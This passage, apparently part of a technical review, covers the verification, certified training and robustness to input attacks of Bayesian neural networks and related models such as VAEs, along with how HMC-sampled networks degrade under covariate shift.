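Verification has advanced much further for networks with fixed weights than for Bayesian networks. The 2026 competition included two image classifiers with 2.5 and 3.8 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR-10. The best program, α,β-CROWN, proved robustness in 127 of 200 cases and found counterexamples in 33, within 100 seconds each. Its developers had proposed this benchmark and had already removed the images that a simpler method could verify. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights.

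Ladner and colleagues also report certified accuracies for networks trained to be easy to certify, using all 10,000 test images and up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The ordinary networks' 35.5% at a budget of 8/255 is almost the same as the Bayesian CIFAR-10 network's 35.6% at a budget of zero. The first figure is a share of images, though, and the second is an average posterior probability. The ordinary networks also had the advantage of being trained for certification, unlike the Bayesian network. Even so, the difference in budgets shows how much the extra search over weights reduces the robustness that can be proved.

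Some of this progress may carry over to BNNs. Any verification program for ordinary networks can check the networks in an HMC sample one at a time. Checking weight boxes requires a program that also handles ranges of weights, such as ModelStar, which Muhammad Usama Zubair and colleagues published in 2026. Batten and colleagues expect tighter verification methods to help with their two main difficulties, the number of weights and the looseness of bound propagation.

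Software errors can make any certificate wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the program in fourth place gave 94. In the longer term, the organisers want to require each program to produce a proof of robustness as well as a verdict. No such check existed for the 2020 BNN results, and the error in their code was found only when another group reused the code.

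### Which posterior does a certificate cover?

Every certificate here applies to the approximate posterior that the BNN actually uses. For VI, that is the fitted Gaussian, and for HMC it is the stored list of networks. To extend a result to the exact posterior, one would need to know how far apart the two distributions are. If their total variation distance is $\tau$, no event can differ in probability by more than $\tau$ between them, so

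$$P_{\text{safe}}^{\text{exact}} \ge P_{\text{safe}}^{\text{approx}} - \tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.05$, a certified value of 90% would guarantee 85% for the exact posterior. But nobody can compute $\tau$ for a neural network of realistic size, and for a mean-field Gaussian it may be close to 1. For a finite list of HMC draws, $\tau$ equals 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing, because the exact posterior assigns zero probability to any finite set of weight settings. So although a certificate can support the use of a particular trained BNN, it can't establish whether exact Bayesian inference makes networks robust.

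## How can robustness be built into Bayesian training?

Most of the BNNs in the experiments above learned only from unaltered images, so nothing in their training favoured networks that resist attack. Several methods instead put attacked images, or a bound on the damage an attack could do, into the likelihood, so that the posterior gives more weight to networks that classify the whole $\epsilon$-ball around each training image correctly. These methods make BNNs much more robust, but there is little evidence that the resulting BNNs are more robust than ordinary networks trained in the same way.

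### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard defence for ordinary networks. It runs PGD on a batch of training images, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, applied the same idea to variational inference. They look for the Gaussian distribution $q(w)$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \min_{\|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid\tilde{x}_i,w)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

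With $\alpha = 1$ and a budget of zero, this is the usual variational inference objective. The minimum is outside the expectation, so the attacker must find a single altered image that works against the networks on average.

Liu and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to be less than 1 because the full penalty can be too strong for a small dataset or a large network. Reducing $\alpha$ to below 1 has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying the data term by $1/\alpha$, as if each training image had been observed $1/\alpha$ times. With $\alpha = 0.1$, 5,000 images count as 50,000, and the distribution over weights becomes narrower than the data justify.

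Liu and colleagues found that a BNN was no more robust than an ordinary network without adversarial training, but much more robust with it. Six years later, Feng and colleagues found the same for BNNs without adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet-143 is a 143-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection.

| Data and budget | Adversarial training, no attack | Adv-BNN, no attack | Adversarial training, PGD | Adv-BNN, PGD |
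|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 31.1 | 45.4 |
| STL-10, 0.035 | 63.2 | 59.9 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet-143, 0.01 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |

Their PGD attack drew one new network from $q$ at each step and followed that network's gradient. They argued that the noise in these gradients would cancel over many steps, and they found that even 1,000 steps hardly lowered the accuracy further. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, and the most common sign can differ from the sign of the average. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss at a rate of 10 in one network out of five and lowers it at a rate of 1 in the other four. The average rate is +1.2, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. A randomly drawn network gives the opposite sign four times out of five, and taking more steps doesn't correct this.

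*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) repeated the STL-10 test with an attack that averages the gradient over many networks at every step. The table again gives accuracy in per cent. An ordinary network has only one gradient, so averaging doesn't apply to it.

| Training | No attack | 0.035, one network per step | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one network per step | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
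| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.9 | 30.6 | n/a | 10.8 | n/a |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

The averaged attack removed Adv-BNN's advantage. At a budget of 0.035, Adv-BNN's accuracy fell from 37.6% to 30.3%, just below the ordinary network's 30.6%. Part of the original lead also came from a weak baseline, since Zimmermann raised the ordinary network's robust accuracy from 27.4% to 30.6% by adjusting its training settings.

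Training on averaged attacks put the BNN ahead again, by 0.6 percentage points at a perturbation size of 0.035 and by 2.6 points at 0.07. With 8,000 test images, the 0.6-point gap could easily be chance. The 2.6-point gap is too large for that, but Zimmermann notes that the choice of training settings could explain the BNN's small advantage. The original Adv-BNN was also 6 points more accurate on unaltered images than the retuned ordinary network, with almost the same robust accuracy, so averaging may have some benefit.

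Zimmermann could not test CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, where the reported leads were larger, because of problems in the published code. Zimmermann's attack also averages the networks' separate losses. Attacking the loss of the averaged prediction, as Feng and colleagues recommend, might lower the BNN's figures further.

### Keeping the networks different

A Gaussian approximation draws all its networks from one region of weight space, and they may share the same weaknesses. Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, instead train $n$ networks in parallel and push them apart, using a method called Stein variational gradient descent. With step size $s$, each network's weights change by

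$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - s\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j}\mathcal{L}(w_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big].$$

The kernel $k$ is 1 when two networks have identical weights and falls towards zero as their weights move apart. The first term lowers the loss on attacked images, updating each network with gradients from similar networks as well as its own. The second term pushes similar networks apart, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly.

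Doan and colleagues also add a penalty on the difference between the mutual information $I(y;w)$ for an original image and for its attacked version. The intuition is that a robust model should get the same information from both. But equal information doesn't imply a correct prediction. If all the networks confidently agree on the right label for the original and on the same wrong label for the attacked version, the mutual information is close to zero in both cases, and so is the penalty. Correct predictions on attacked images therefore still depend mostly on the loss on those images. They prove that minimising the penalty brings the risk under attack towards the ordinary risk, but the proof assumes that the distribution of attacked images is sufficiently close to that of the originals.

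Doan and colleagues report gains of up to 20% over both ordinary adversarial training and Adv-BNN under PGD at a budget of 0.035 on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They average the gradient over networks when they construct attacks, which avoids the fault that Zimmermann found. But they too use the average of the networks' separate losses rather than the loss of the averaged prediction. These differ most when the networks disagree, and this method deliberately makes them disagree, so an attack on the averaged prediction would be an especially important test.

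### Sampling the attacker as well

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of attack at one budget, and the network may do badly against a stronger attacker. Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, responded by putting a probability distribution on the attacker's altered dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$ as well as on the weights. Their method alternates between drawing weights that suit the current altered data and drawing altered data that the current weights handle badly:

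$$p(w\mid\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\propto e^{-L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}};\,w)}\,p(w), \qquad p(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}\mid w,\mathcal{D})\propto e^{+L(\tilde{\mathcal{D}};\,w)-\alpha c(\tilde{\mathcal{D}},\mathcal{D})}.$$

Here $L$ is the total loss, $c$ is the cost of altering the data and $\alpha$ now weights that cost. Alternating draws like this is called Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution, provided that both conditional distributions come from that joint distribution.

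*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, which Pablo Arce, Roi Naveiro and David Ríos Insua published in October 2025, proves that these two don't. The conflict comes from the opposite signs in front of $L$. Take two weight settings, A and B, and two altered datasets, 1 and 2. Suppose the loss is 0 for A on dataset 1 and for B on dataset 2, and 1 for the other two combinations. Any joint distribution has an odds ratio

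$$\frac{P(A,1)\,P(B,2)}{P(A,2)\,P(B,1)},$$

which one can calculate from either set of conditional probabilities with the same result. The rule for drawing weights gives $e^2$, or about 7.4, because it favours the combinations with low loss. The rule for drawing data gives $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, because it favours the combinations with high loss. No joint distribution has both odds ratios.

Alternating draws may still converge to a stable distribution over weights, but that distribution is not a posterior. Arce and colleagues stress that this criticism is formal and does not rule out the algorithm being useful. In the published NIPS reviews of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018), one reviewer had already pointed out that the paper didn't analyse the joint distribution. The same reviewer considered the method slightly better than other adversarial training methods on FashionMNIST and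 traffic signs, while another noticed that it did slightly worse at small budgets.

### A likelihood that includes the worst case

All these methods use attacks during training, so they have the usual weakness that an attack may miss the worst input. In their 2021 work, Wicker and colleagues train with a bound instead. They replace the likelihood of each training label with a "robust likelihood", which in its main form is

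$$p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,w) = \lambda\,p(y\mid x,w) + (1-\lambda)\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}p(y\mid\tilde{x},w).$$

This mixes the probability of the label at the clean image with its lowest probability anywhere in the ball. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the ordinary likelihood, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the worst-case probability. The main experiments use $\lambda = 0.25$. More generally, one can average the worst-case probability over any distribution of perturbation budgets.

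Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so Wicker and colleagues use IBP to find a range for each label's final score over the whole ball. They take the bottom of the range for the correct label and the top for every other label, then apply the softmax. There may be no single image that produces all these scores, so the result can be lower than the true minimum but never higher.

Suppose there are two labels. At the clean image, the correct label has a score of 2.5 and the other has 0.75, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.85. Over the ball, the correct score lies in [2, 3] and the other in [0, 1.5]. The worst combination is 2 against 1.5, with a probability of 0.62. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the bound on the robust likelihood is

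$$0.25\times0.85 + 0.75\times0.62 \approx 0.68.$$

Training raises the IBP value, which is a lower bound on the true robust likelihood, so the true value must be at least that high. PGD may miss the worst image and can therefore overestimate the minimum likelihood, so raising its estimate doesn't guarantee anything about the true value.

IBP is also easier to use here than when certifying a variational posterior with boxes of weights, because the likelihood is defined for one weight setting at a time and only the image has to vary.

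### Changing VI and HMC

Wicker and colleagues made the same change to five methods of approximate inference. In their variational algorithm, each step works as follows:

1. Choose a batch of training images and draw one weight setting from the current Gaussian.
2. Compute the label probabilities for the clean images.
3. Run IBP through the same network and compute the worst-case probabilities.
4. Mix the two with weight $\lambda$, take the negative logarithm, and add the divergence from the prior.
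5. Use the gradient and curvature of this loss to update the Gaussian's means and precisions (inverse variances).

The interval bound propagation (IBP) bound is differentiable, so gradients can be computed through it as for any other part of the loss. During training, the perturbation budget gradually increases to 10% above the budget to be certified.

For HMC, only the surface on which the particle moves has to change. Its height becomes the negative logarithm of the prior times the robust likelihood. Wicker and colleagues started these HMC runs from a network already trained for ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent, so that the chain began nearer its target. After a short warm-up, they kept 25 draws of 25 steps each. Such a short run probably explored only a small region around its starting point.

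### From networks to the averaged prediction

The robust likelihood favours networks that are individually robust, but the final prediction is an average over $N$ sampled networks. To certify that average, Wicker and colleagues run IBP on each sampled network. They average the lower bounds on the correct label's probability and, for each other label, the upper bounds. If the correct label's averaged lower bound is higher than every other label's averaged upper bound, no input change within the budget can alter the prediction.

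For example, suppose three networks choose between two labels, and the lower bounds on the correct label's probability are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The correct label's average probability is then at least 0.63, so the other label's is at most 0.37. These bounds certify the prediction even though the third network may fail. As with the weight boxes, the method does not account for any robustness that comes from networks failing on different images.

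As before, the guarantee is certain only for a fixed list of networks and becomes statistical if the system draws new networks for each prediction.

### What certified training achieved

On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and tested them at a budget of 0.1. After ordinary training, certified accuracy was zero for every inference method, including HMC, which had remained fairly accurate under PGD. When they used PGD to estimate the worst case during training, accuracy under PGD rose to around 80%, but certified accuracy stayed at zero. Training with IBP kept accuracy under PGD at a similar level and raised certified accuracy to as much as 75%.

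IBP bounds are often very loose for networks trained in other ways, so part of the effect of IBP training is to make a network easier to analyse. To check that this wasn't the whole effect, Wicker and colleagues used tighter linear bounds to measure the largest budget at which each image could be certified. This budget was roughly twice as large after IBP training as after either ordinary or PGD training.

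The best certified accuracy was 73% on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1 and 50% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack was around 60%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best method was SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits during training. IBP training also made the networks more uncertain about unfamiliar images.

The results depend on the training settings. For the basic form of VI on MNIST, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy by about 50 percentage points. Training with a smaller budget than the test budget gave worse certificates, but for some methods a much larger budget also hurt the results. Wicker and colleagues also tried drawing the budget at random from a Rayleigh or an exponential distribution. This improved accuracy under PGD by 4 or 5% on average when they trained with PGD, but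 gave worse results when they trained with IBP.

These budgets are smaller than those usually used in research on attacks, which are three times as large on MNIST (0.3) and eight times as large on CIFAR-10 (8/255). The certificates do not rule out adversarial examples at those larger distances.

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues could describe a BNN's certified accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1/255 as comparable to the state of the art for ordinary networks, but it no longer is. The ordinary networks in the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues have a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255. Any image that is safe at 2/255 is also safe at 1/255, so their certified accuracy at the smaller budget is at least 16 points higher than the BNN's.

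The gap isn't a fair measure of how much using a posterior lowers certified accuracy, because the newer results also benefit from later training methods and long verification times, and the BNN had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers. A better test would be to train a BNN and a single network of the same size with the same IBP loss, then compare their certified accuracy.

### Is a worst-case likelihood still Bayesian?

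Wicker and colleagues present their method as principled Bayesian inference with a different likelihood. They average over the attack budget, which they treat as a random quantity that is zero with probability $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ otherwise. They argue that the result is a marginal probability and therefore well defined. On this reading, setting $\lambda$ to 0.25 means assuming that an attacker alters 75% of inputs.

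However, the robust likelihood is not generally a probability distribution over labels, because the worst image depends on the label. Suppose there are two labels, and the probability of label 1 ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 over the ball. The worst-case probabilities are then 0.4 for label 1 and 0.3 for label 2, which add up to 0.7. They add up to 1 only if the network's prediction is constant over the ball. The robust likelihood therefore favors insensitive networks whatever the training labels are. This is useful for robustness, but the preference doesn't come from evidence in the labels.

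Generalised Bayesian inference offers a better justification. As *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* explains, one can replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss $\mathcal{L}$ and still define a distribution over weights,

$$q(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto e^{-\mathcal{L}(w,\,\mathcal{D})}\,p(w),$$

known as a Gibbs posterior. It makes the best trade-off between a low expected loss and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The ordinary posterior is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

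In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the worst-case loss has an exact formula. If the attacker can move each input by a distance of at most $\delta$, the loss for one example is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\big(|y-w^\top x|+\delta\|w\|_2\big)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker adds $\delta\|w\|_2$ to every prediction error, so large weights become more costly. With weights of length 2 and a budget of 0.1, for example, an error of 0.5 becomes 0.7.

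A Gibbs posterior doesn't need a likelihood that adds up to 1, but its spread is harder to interpret. Doubling the loss makes the distribution narrower without any new data, and a general loss has no natural scale, unlike a log-likelihood. The disagreement among networks drawn from the posterior therefore depends partly on the chosen scale, which matters if users treat that disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

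Another objection is that robust training changes the assumed origin of the data. People labelled the original training images, but the modified model treats each label as if it came from an altered image that nobody saw. This is reasonable as long as no change within the budget alters the true label. With larger budgets, the model learns to be confident about ambiguous images.

### A probabilistic attacker

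The 2025 framework of Arce and colleagues makes these assumptions explicit by modeling the attacker as a "stochastic channel", a conditional distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$ over the altered image $x'$ given the original $x$ and the weights $w$. The channel might add random noise, run a particular attack and then add noise, or choose at random among several attacks. It can also be another neural network that learns to attack.

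In the training-time form, the label comes from the altered image. Because nobody observes that image, the likelihood averages over it:

$$p(y\mid x,w) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,w)}\big[p(y\mid x',w)\big].$$

If the channel always gives the worst image and training finds a single best weight setting with a flat prior, this becomes ordinary adversarial training. The logarithm of an average is awkward to optimise, so Arce and colleagues maximise the average of the logarithm, which is never higher. After training, the BNN makes predictions as usual. Robust training took 4.69 milliseconds per batch on MNIST, compared with 2.48 for standard training.

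If the channel depends only on the image and the weights, as in this formula, the likelihoods of all labels add up to 1. But the attacks in the experiments also use the true label to alter the image, so in practice the method has the same difficulty as the robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues.

In the test-time form, training is unchanged and the label belongs to the original image, as it does in reality. When an image $x'$ arrives, the system considers which originals could have produced it and averages its predictions over them. Arce and colleagues use the training images $x_i$ as candidates, so the prediction from $S$ sampled networks is

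$$p(y\mid x',\mathcal{D})\approx\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_i v_{si}\,p(y\mid x_i,w_s), \qquad v_{si}=\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,w_s)}{\sum_k p(x'\mid x_k,w_s)}.$$

Suppose only two candidates are plausible, a 4 and a 9, and the channel is three times as likely to have produced $x'$ from the 4. The prediction is then three quarters of the network's output for the 4 plus one quarter of its output for the 9. The networks classify only training images, and the new image affects only the weights $v_{si}$, so the method resembles a nearest-neighbour classifier.

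In this "offline" version, all sampled networks count equally. An "online" version gives more weight to networks under which the received image is more probable. Both require a lot of computation. The online version took 2,470 milliseconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 for a standard BNN, even though it used only five networks and 100 training images.

The two forms also give different predictions in general. Arce and colleagues prove this with a linear model in which the test-time form has an extra source of variance, because the original input remains uncertain even after the altered one has been observed.

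### Results on handwritten digits

In their MNIST tests, Arce and colleagues limited the attacker's change to an L2 norm of 2. This is about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly over 784 pixels, but an attacker can concentrate it on a few. The mixture channel adds random noise alone to 40% of images and applies one-step attacks with three different objectives to the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

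| Training or defence | No attack | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96 | 32 | 6 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| One-step attacks with noise, all images | 84 | 72 | 58 |
| One-step attacks with noise, half of images | 96 | 81 | 67 |
| Mixture channel | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Learned attacker, all images | 59 | 54 | 47 |
| Learned attacker, half of images | 96 | 81 | 60 |
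| Test-time, offline | 87 | 80 | 77 |
| Test-time, online | 89 | 83 | 81 |

The mixture channel raised accuracy under PGD from 6% to 70% without reducing accuracy on unaltered digits. Keeping some unattacked images in training helped preserve accuracy on unaltered digits. With the learned attacker, it was 96% when half the training images were attacked, but only 59% when all were.

The adversarial-training baseline is too weak to show that a stochastic channel is better than standard adversarial training. It was trained on one-step attacks, whereas the standard method uses PGD with many steps. Its accuracy fell from 44% under a one-step attack to 14% under PGD, so the training gave little protection against multi-step attacks. It also did worse than the undefended BNN under an attack that raises entropy, with 79% accuracy compared with 89%. In a regression test on California house prices,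 its typical error under PGD was 1.69, about four times the undefended model's 0.43. Because the defence made the model so much worse, its training probably went wrong.

In this comparison, adding noise to one-step attacks raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67% with the same share of attacked images. All the models in the table are BNNs, so an ordinary network trained on the same mixture might have done just as well.

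The test-time defences had the highest accuracy under PGD, but the paper doesn't describe an attack designed to target their weighting of training images. They also made very confident mistakes. The offline version's average log loss on unaltered digits was 10.18, compared with 0.12 for the undefended BNN. Its predictions were correct for 87% of the digits, so a loss that high means it gave the true label almost no probability in many of the remaining cases.

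In regression, the benefits varied by dataset. On wine quality, PGD raised the undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to 15.19, while the mixture channel kept it to 1.09. On California house prices, the mixture channel's error under PGD was larger than the undefended model's (0.52 against 0.43), although its predicted distributions fitted the data slightly better.

### Certified training when the randomness is smaller

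Variational autoencoders (VAEs) are another kind of model with random outputs. An encoder network turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers, called the latent code. The model draws a code from this distribution, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image. A VAE isn't a BNN because its weights are fixed, but as with a BNN, proving that it is robust requires bounds that cover a whole distribution.

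*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced CIVET, a method for training VAEs with certified robustness. Interval bound propagation (IBP) first bounds the means and standard deviations that the encoder can produce for any image in the $\epsilon$-ball. CIVET then finds a box $\mathcal{S}$ of latent codes that contains at least $1-\delta$ of the probability mass of every Gaussian within those bounds, and IBP bounds the decoder's largest reconstruction error over the box. For any attack within the budget, the reconstruction error stays within this bound with probability at least $1-\delta$.

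Suppose there is a single latent variable whose mean can lie anywhere in [0.2, 0.4] and whose standard deviation is at most 0.1. The interval [0.035, 0.565] then contains at least 95% of the probability under every possible Gaussian. These calculations are differentiable, so CIVET can train the encoder and decoder to lower the bound. It combines three boxes, containing 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, because using only the largest makes the bound loose.

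The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error. The certified values are upper bounds that hold with 95% probability.

| Data and budget | Standard, no attack | CIVET, no attack | Standard, certified | PGD training, certified | CIVET, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.0027 | 0.1426 | 0.0648 | 0.0089 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0023 | 0.0031 | 0.1884 | 0.0972 | 0.0274 |
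| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 | 0.0340 | 0.0167 | 0.0055 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.0041 | 0.0062 | 0.2098 | 0.0760 | 0.0153 |

As with BNNs, training on PGD attacks improved the certificates much less than training on the bound itself. CIVET also gave useful bounds at the usual attack budgets of 0.3 and 8/255, although reconstruction errors can't be compared directly with certified accuracy. Its main drawback was slow training, which took 296 minutes on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 45 for standard training. Using only the largest box reduced this to 86 minutes but raised the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0219.

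In principle, the same approach could train a variational BNN, using a box of weights instead of a box of latent codes. The certificate would bound $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability that a sampled network is safe. This would be harder because a BNN has far more random quantities. Xu and colleagues used latent codes of 32 numbers for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10, whereas even the small 128-unit MNIST network discussed earlier has 101,770 random weights. IBP would have to carry a range for every weight through the network at each training step.

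## How do Bayesian neural networks behave under covariate shift?

When the input distribution shifts, single networks usually become overconfident and less accurate. Deep ensembles and several approximate BNNs degrade less, but BNNs sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which should approximate the exact posterior more closely, can do much worse than a single network. This can happen because the training data often leave some combinations of weights undetermined. These combinations remain random under the posterior, and a corrupted input can make them affect the prediction.

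### Early results with approximate methods

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) compared ensembles, dropout, variational inference and other methods on images, text and online advertising data. For CIFAR-10, it tested 20-layer ResNets on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption at five severity levels. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the Brier score and calibration error across these versions; lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so predictions with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy have a gap of 0.2.

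| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Single network, rescaled | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

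Adjusting the rescaled network's confidence on unaltered validation images works for mild corruption but fails as the corruption gets stronger. More weights alone don't explain the ensemble's lead, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

The other approximate methods were less consistent. On ImageNet, dropout had a worse median Brier score than a single network (0.754 against 0.733). VI was the least accurate method on ordinary MNIST digits but did best on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get VI working on ImageNet, and their CIFAR-10 version was only partly Bayesian, with one variational layer in each block of the network.

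### HMC does worse

In their large HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues found that a better approximation to the posterior was less robust, contrary to what the earlier results suggested. Their HMC ResNet-20 was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the MAP estimate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. On the most heavily pixelated images, which a person could still easily recognise, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for MAP.

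Izmailov and colleagues studied Bayesian neural networks under covariate shift, using smaller networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. They compared HMC with a MAP estimate and a deep ensemble of ten networks. Each HMC run took thousands of steps per draw and kept 90 draws.

With a convolutional network on MNIST, the ensemble consistently beat the BNNs under corruption, and on many corruptions a single MAP network did too. When the images were brighter or foggy, a BNN with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. The BNNs were competitive when the digits had only been sheared, scaled, rotated or moved. On SVHN's house numbers, they were nearly 20 points behind both MAP and the ensemble, but with a fully connected network all methods did about equally well.

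On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, noise was the main problem, and the BNNs were less accurate than MAP under all four kinds of noise. They beat MAP on STL-10 photographs from the nine classes the two datasets share, but were well behind the ensemble.

On average, the small CIFAR-10 BNNs had better calibration and log-likelihood than MAP, but under strong corruption they were much worse than the ensemble on both measures. Under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, they were also worse than MAP.

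More draws would not have solved the problem. For a fully connected network on MNIST, accuracy on brightened images was 23.7% with 10 draws and 23.4% with 1,200. On images with an added stripe, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 38.0%, but most of this gain came within the first 100 draws.

### Weights that never affect training

MNIST has a simple example of the cause. Some pixels near the edge of the image are black in every training example. Write $u_k$ for the value of pixel $k$, with black as zero. Hidden unit $j$ in a fully connected network has the output

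$$z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k u_k w_{kj} + b_j\Big),$$

where $b_j$ is the bias and $\phi$ is the activation function. If pixel $k$ is always zero, the weight $w_{kj}$ is always multiplied by zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on it. If the prior also treats this weight as independent of the others, the posterior factorises:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) = p(w_{\text{rest}}\mid\mathcal{D})\,p(w_{kj}).$$

The weight's posterior is therefore the same as its prior. HMC samples the weight from that prior, while MAP sets it to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for a Gaussian centred on zero. The weight has no effect on predictions when the pixel is black. If noise brightens the pixel, the BNN multiplies the pixel's value by a random weight, which can change its prediction, while the MAP network's prediction stays the same because its weight is zero.

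Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 3 affects 100 such pixels, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise then adds a random amount to each hidden unit's score, with a standard deviation of

$$3\times0.1\times\sqrt{100} = 3.$$

Averaging over many networks does not cancel the effect of these random amounts, as it would in a linear model, because ReLU units are nonlinear. For example, a unit with an original score of −1 outputs zero without the added noise, but with the noise its average output across networks is about 0.76.

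Izmailov and colleagues also prove that as the value of one such pixel grows, its contribution in each sampled ReLU network eventually outweighs the rest of the image, and the predicted label depends only on the network's weights. The proof assumes that the pixel gives one class the highest score, without a tie, and that the other weights are bounded. A Gaussian prior does not guarantee that bound. If this happened in every network, the averaged prediction would be the same label for all images and would be right for about 10% of MNIST digits.

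The lemma applies to the exact posterior, so perfect sampling would not remove the problem. The online post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* argues that the 2021 HMC sampler did not cover the posterior properly, which is a reasonable concern about the original experiment because the chains had not fully mixed.

Undetermined weights are also especially easy to sample. In the covariate-shift paper, each HMC trajectory had a length of $\pi\sigma/2$, where $\sigma$ is the prior's standard deviation. With unit mass, a weight governed only by its Gaussian prior oscillates with period $2\pi\sigma$, so each trajectory covers a quarter of an oscillation. The weight's final position is then $\sigma$ times its random initial momentum and doesn't depend on where it started. Apart from small numerical errors, every accepted trajectory gives an undetermined weight a new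 independent draw from its prior, however slowly the rest of the network mixes.

### From black pixels to linear dependence

The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant over the training set:

$$\sum_k c_k u_k = c_0.$$

The black pixel is the special case in which one $c_k$ is 1 and everything else is zero. Suppose every first-layer weight and bias has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$, and scale the constants so that the sum of their squares, including $c_0^2$, is 1. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the combination

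$$\sum_k c_k w_{kj} - c_0 b_j$$

keeps its prior distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2)$, while MAP sets it to zero. The proof rotates the input axes until the constant direction becomes a single input that is always zero. The rotation leaves the Gaussian prior unchanged, so the black-pixel argument applies.

For example, suppose two pixels have equal values in every training image. The weights (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) then give the same score for each of these images, and both give a score of 1 when the two pixels equal 1. If noise changes the pixels to 1.5 and 0.5, the first pair of weights still gives 1 but the second gives 2.5. MAP estimation selects the first pair over the second because its weights are smaller, whereas the posterior includes both.

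The dependence doesn't have to be exact. In Bayesian linear regression with noise variance 1, $n$ training examples with variance $s^2$ along some direction add $ns^2$ to the posterior precision (inverse variance) of the corresponding weight. With MNIST's 60,000 images and $s = 0.04$, they add 96. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a precision of 100, so the data only reduce the weight's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.07. A neural network isn't linear, but this suggests that its weights along nearly constant directions can also stay close to the prior.

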